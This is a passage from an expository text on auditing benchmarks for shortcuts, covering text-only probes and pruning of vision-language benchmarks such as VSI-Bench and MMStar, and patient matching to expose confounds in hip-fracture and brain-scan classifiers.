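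Similarly, if one item of a pair is in the training parts and the other is in the held-out part, a probe that has learned the question's answer from the first item will give the wrong answer for the second. The score can then fall far below chance and may hide a real shortcut that raises it, so both items have to stay in the same part.

### Removing the questions a probe can answer

Brown and colleagues also use the probe's scores to prune a benchmark. Like AFLite, their Iterative Bias Pruning method removes the most predictable questions in batches and reruns the probe after each batch, because each removal changes the statistics of the remaining questions. The probe receives only the text, so the method does not target questions that are easy because the image makes the answer obvious.

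Brown and colleagues created VSI-Bench-Debiased, the best-known result of this work, with separate handwritten filters for each type of question rather than with that algorithm. The filters used statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category, and they removed 2,768 of 5,130 questions (54%). The fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video.

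Removing the questions that are easiest to guess widened the gap between the scores with and without video from 12.4 to 16.7 points. This gap is more informative than the expected drop in the score without video, because it shows how much the video contributes. The table compares this result with those from other ways of removing questions.

| Method | Questions removed | Gap between scores with and without video |
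|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 |
| Random removal | 54% | 12.4 on average |
| Iterative pruning, regardless of question type | 19.5% | 12.4 |
| Iterative pruning, same share of each type | 54% | 14.1 |
| Iterative pruning, same number per type as the hand filters | 54% | 14.5 and 14.7 (two runs) |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |

The automatic method worked about half as well as the filters written by people who knew the templates, and at the smaller removal rate it did not change the gap. When pruning regardless of question type, the algorithm treated multiple-choice and numerical questions separately but did not divide them further.

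The hand filters also changed what the benchmark tests. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, leaving 54 medium and 212 easy questions. The different mix of tasks might therefore explain part of a wider gap, but it cannot explain all of it, because automatic pruning widened the gap even when it removed the same share of every question type. Scores on the original and filtered versions are still not comparable, and Brown and colleagues release the filtered version as a separate benchmark.

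The benefit also depends on the model. For Cambrian-S, a model trained for spatial reasoning in video, the filters widened the gap from 19.2 to 26.0 points. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which scored only 27.0 without video, they narrowed it by half a point. This makes sense if a model that has never learned the shortcuts gains little from them. On MMMU, removing 100 questions changed LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range produced by removing questions at random. This is expected if MMMU has few patterns to learn, but the test is weak because the same model's gap also barely changed on VSI-Bench.

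A probe can only establish the minimum extent of the shortcuts in a test set. Even if Qwen2-7B finds none, a stronger model may, and a text-only probe of any strength will miss a shortcut that combines words with part of the image. Different probes also rank questions differently for removal. Brown and colleagues built a second, faster probe from hand-made statistics. Of the 200 questions that the language model ranked first for removal, only 68 were among the first 1,000 on the second probe's list, compared with about 39 expected by chance.

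VSI-Bench-Debiased still contains shortcuts. Fine-tuning on the 10,000 questions raises LLaVA-Video-7B's score on it by 11.7 points without video and 17.4 points with video. Brown and colleagues did not run the probe again after filtering, although they argue for repeated diagnosis.

### Other audits from 2026

Several other research groups checked benchmarks by withholding the images in 2026, some by training probes and others by prompting many models. Training probes can uncover much larger problems than prompting. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines tests of whether a model identifies unanswerable questions. It uses probes that read the internal representations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B when the model is given only the question or only the image.

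On two parts of the benchmark MM-UPD, the text probe ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones 99.8% and 100% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The unanswerable questions in those parts had been created by removing answer options or using standard phrases, so the wording gave them away. An image probe reached 100% on a part of another benchmark, TUBench, in which portions of the pictures had been masked. Pairing each question with two images would have stopped the text probe but not the image probe.

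Both probes stayed at about 48% on VAD-R, the paper's own benchmark. With only 300 questions, the standard error is roughly three points, so this result rules out a strong shortcut but not a weak one. An exact 50% is possible when the pairs are complete, and the text-only check in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) gave that score on a benchmark that uses identical images or videos for both members of each pair. Zhou and Xiang treat such results as a check on how the benchmark was built, since a score other than chance would reveal a broken pair.

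Results from prompted models confirm that knowledge remains a problem. *MMGist* (2026), which samples eight answers per question, reports text-only accuracy of 51.2% on MMMU, close to GPT-4o's figure, and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams.

*MIRAGE* (2026) tested leading models on six image and video benchmarks, three of them in medicine and biology. On every benchmark, each model's accuracy without images was more than half its accuracy with them. One of the six was MMMU-Pro, whose makers had started by removing the MMMU questions that text-only models could answer. However, accuracy without images includes lucky guesses. On a test with four options, a model that scores 48% with images and only guesses without them would still get about 25% without them, which is more than half.

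Lucky guesses also complicate filtering. *DatBench* (2026) ran 27 models without images to find and remove the questions they could answer. If all 27 only guessed among four options, the probability that at least one would answer a given question correctly would be 99.96%. Dropping every question that any model answered correctly would then remove almost the whole test set, so a designer has to choose how many models must answer a question correctly before it is dropped.

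*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) uses a chance baseline to examine MMStar, whose makers selected questions that language models could not answer without the image. A pool of models was exactly as accurate without the image as with it on 303 of the 1,500 questions (20.2%). When the researchers replaced the text-only answers with unrelated ones, the accuracies still tied on 17.0% of the questions, so only about 48 more questions tied than expected by chance.

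Filtering by what current models can answer also leaves patterns that later models could learn. *NaturalBench* found that the correct answer to MMStar's yes/no questions was "yes" three times as often as "no". For MMStar and each of five other benchmarks, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the text of half the questions and tested it on the other half. It scored well above chance, and sometimes matched a small model fine-tuned with the images. The same training did not raise its score above chance on the NaturalBench benchmark.

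### Matching patients to find out what a model uses

A researcher can also use a balanced test set to diagnose a particular model. The researcher leaves the model unchanged, balances the test data for more and more variables, and notes when the model's score drops.

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) balanced test sets of hip X-rays from a New York hospital system. Only 3% of the images showed a fracture. They kept all 207 fractures in the test set and, for each, chose about one image without a fracture, either at random or as the closest match on a list of variables. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives an image with a fracture a higher score than one without.

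| Images without a fracture | Images in total | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All in the test set | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Random selection | 416 | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Also matched for weight relative to height, pain and recent falls | 416 | 0.67 |
| Also matched for hospital variables, such as scanner and urgency | 411 | 0.52 |

After full matching, the model did no better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval for AUC of 0.46 to 0.58. Most of its apparent skill must have come from signs of patients' characteristics and how the hospital had treated them. The same kind of model could identify the scanner perfectly from the X-ray, and the hospital variables predicted fractures better than the image did, with an AUC of 0.89.

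The row for age and sex shows the risk of matching on too few variables. Researchers often match on these two, and anyone who had stopped there would have concluded that the model recognised fractures. An unrecorded variable could cause the same mistake even after matching on the longest list of variables.

When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the procedure with a hip-fracture model from Australia, its AUC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer variables to match, so this result is somewhat less conclusive. But the Australian model had twice as many training images, and far more of them showed fractures. It also zoomed in on the hip joint first, which may have removed traces of the hospital at the edges of the image.

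Badgeley and colleagues point out that a system working alone may benefit from relying on such variables. The problem arises when a doctor combines the system's output with the patient's age and history, unaware that the output already reflects them. In a simulation of this, combining the image model's prediction with patient data as if they were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

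Matching by discarding examples can distort the score in the opposite direction. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, trained classifiers to predict sex from brain scans. Men have larger brains on average, so the researchers removed people until brain size no longer correlated with sex, which discarded 46.1% of the scans of one type and 39.6% of the other. Accuracy rose in many cases, although having less data and no longer being able to use brain size would be expected to lower it.

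This happened because they removed the people the classifier tended to misclassify. In a simulation chosen to show the effect clearly, the classifier was wrong about 75% of the removed cases and 20% of the rest, so removing those cases raised accuracy from 58.9% to 80.1%. The invented numbers below show how this can happen.

| Group | People | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Men with larger brains | 8 | 5 |
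| Men with smaller brains | 2 | 2 |
| Women with larger brains | 2 | 2 |
| Women with smaller brains | 8 | 5 |

The classifier gets 14 of 20 people right, or 70%. It labels five of the ten people with larger brains as men, and five of the ten with smaller brains, so its answers are unrelated to brain size. To balance the data, a researcher keeps two people from each combination of sex and brain size. On average, the classifier gets 6.5 of these eight right, or 81%. The classifier has not changed and never benefited from brain size. Its accuracy rises because balancing removes most of the people it misjudged.

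The 81% would be correct for a population in which brain size and sex are unrelated, but it is too high for the people in the study. Snoek and colleagues recommend keeping all participants and subtracting the part of each measurement that brain size predicts, fitting the prediction separately in each round of cross-validation. When they fitted it once on all the data, accuracy sometimes fell below chance.

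This kind of upward bias cannot explain the New York fracture model's drop to 0.52. It matters more for reassuring results, because when a score holds steady after matching, the gain from removing hard cases may have offset the loss from removing the shortcut.
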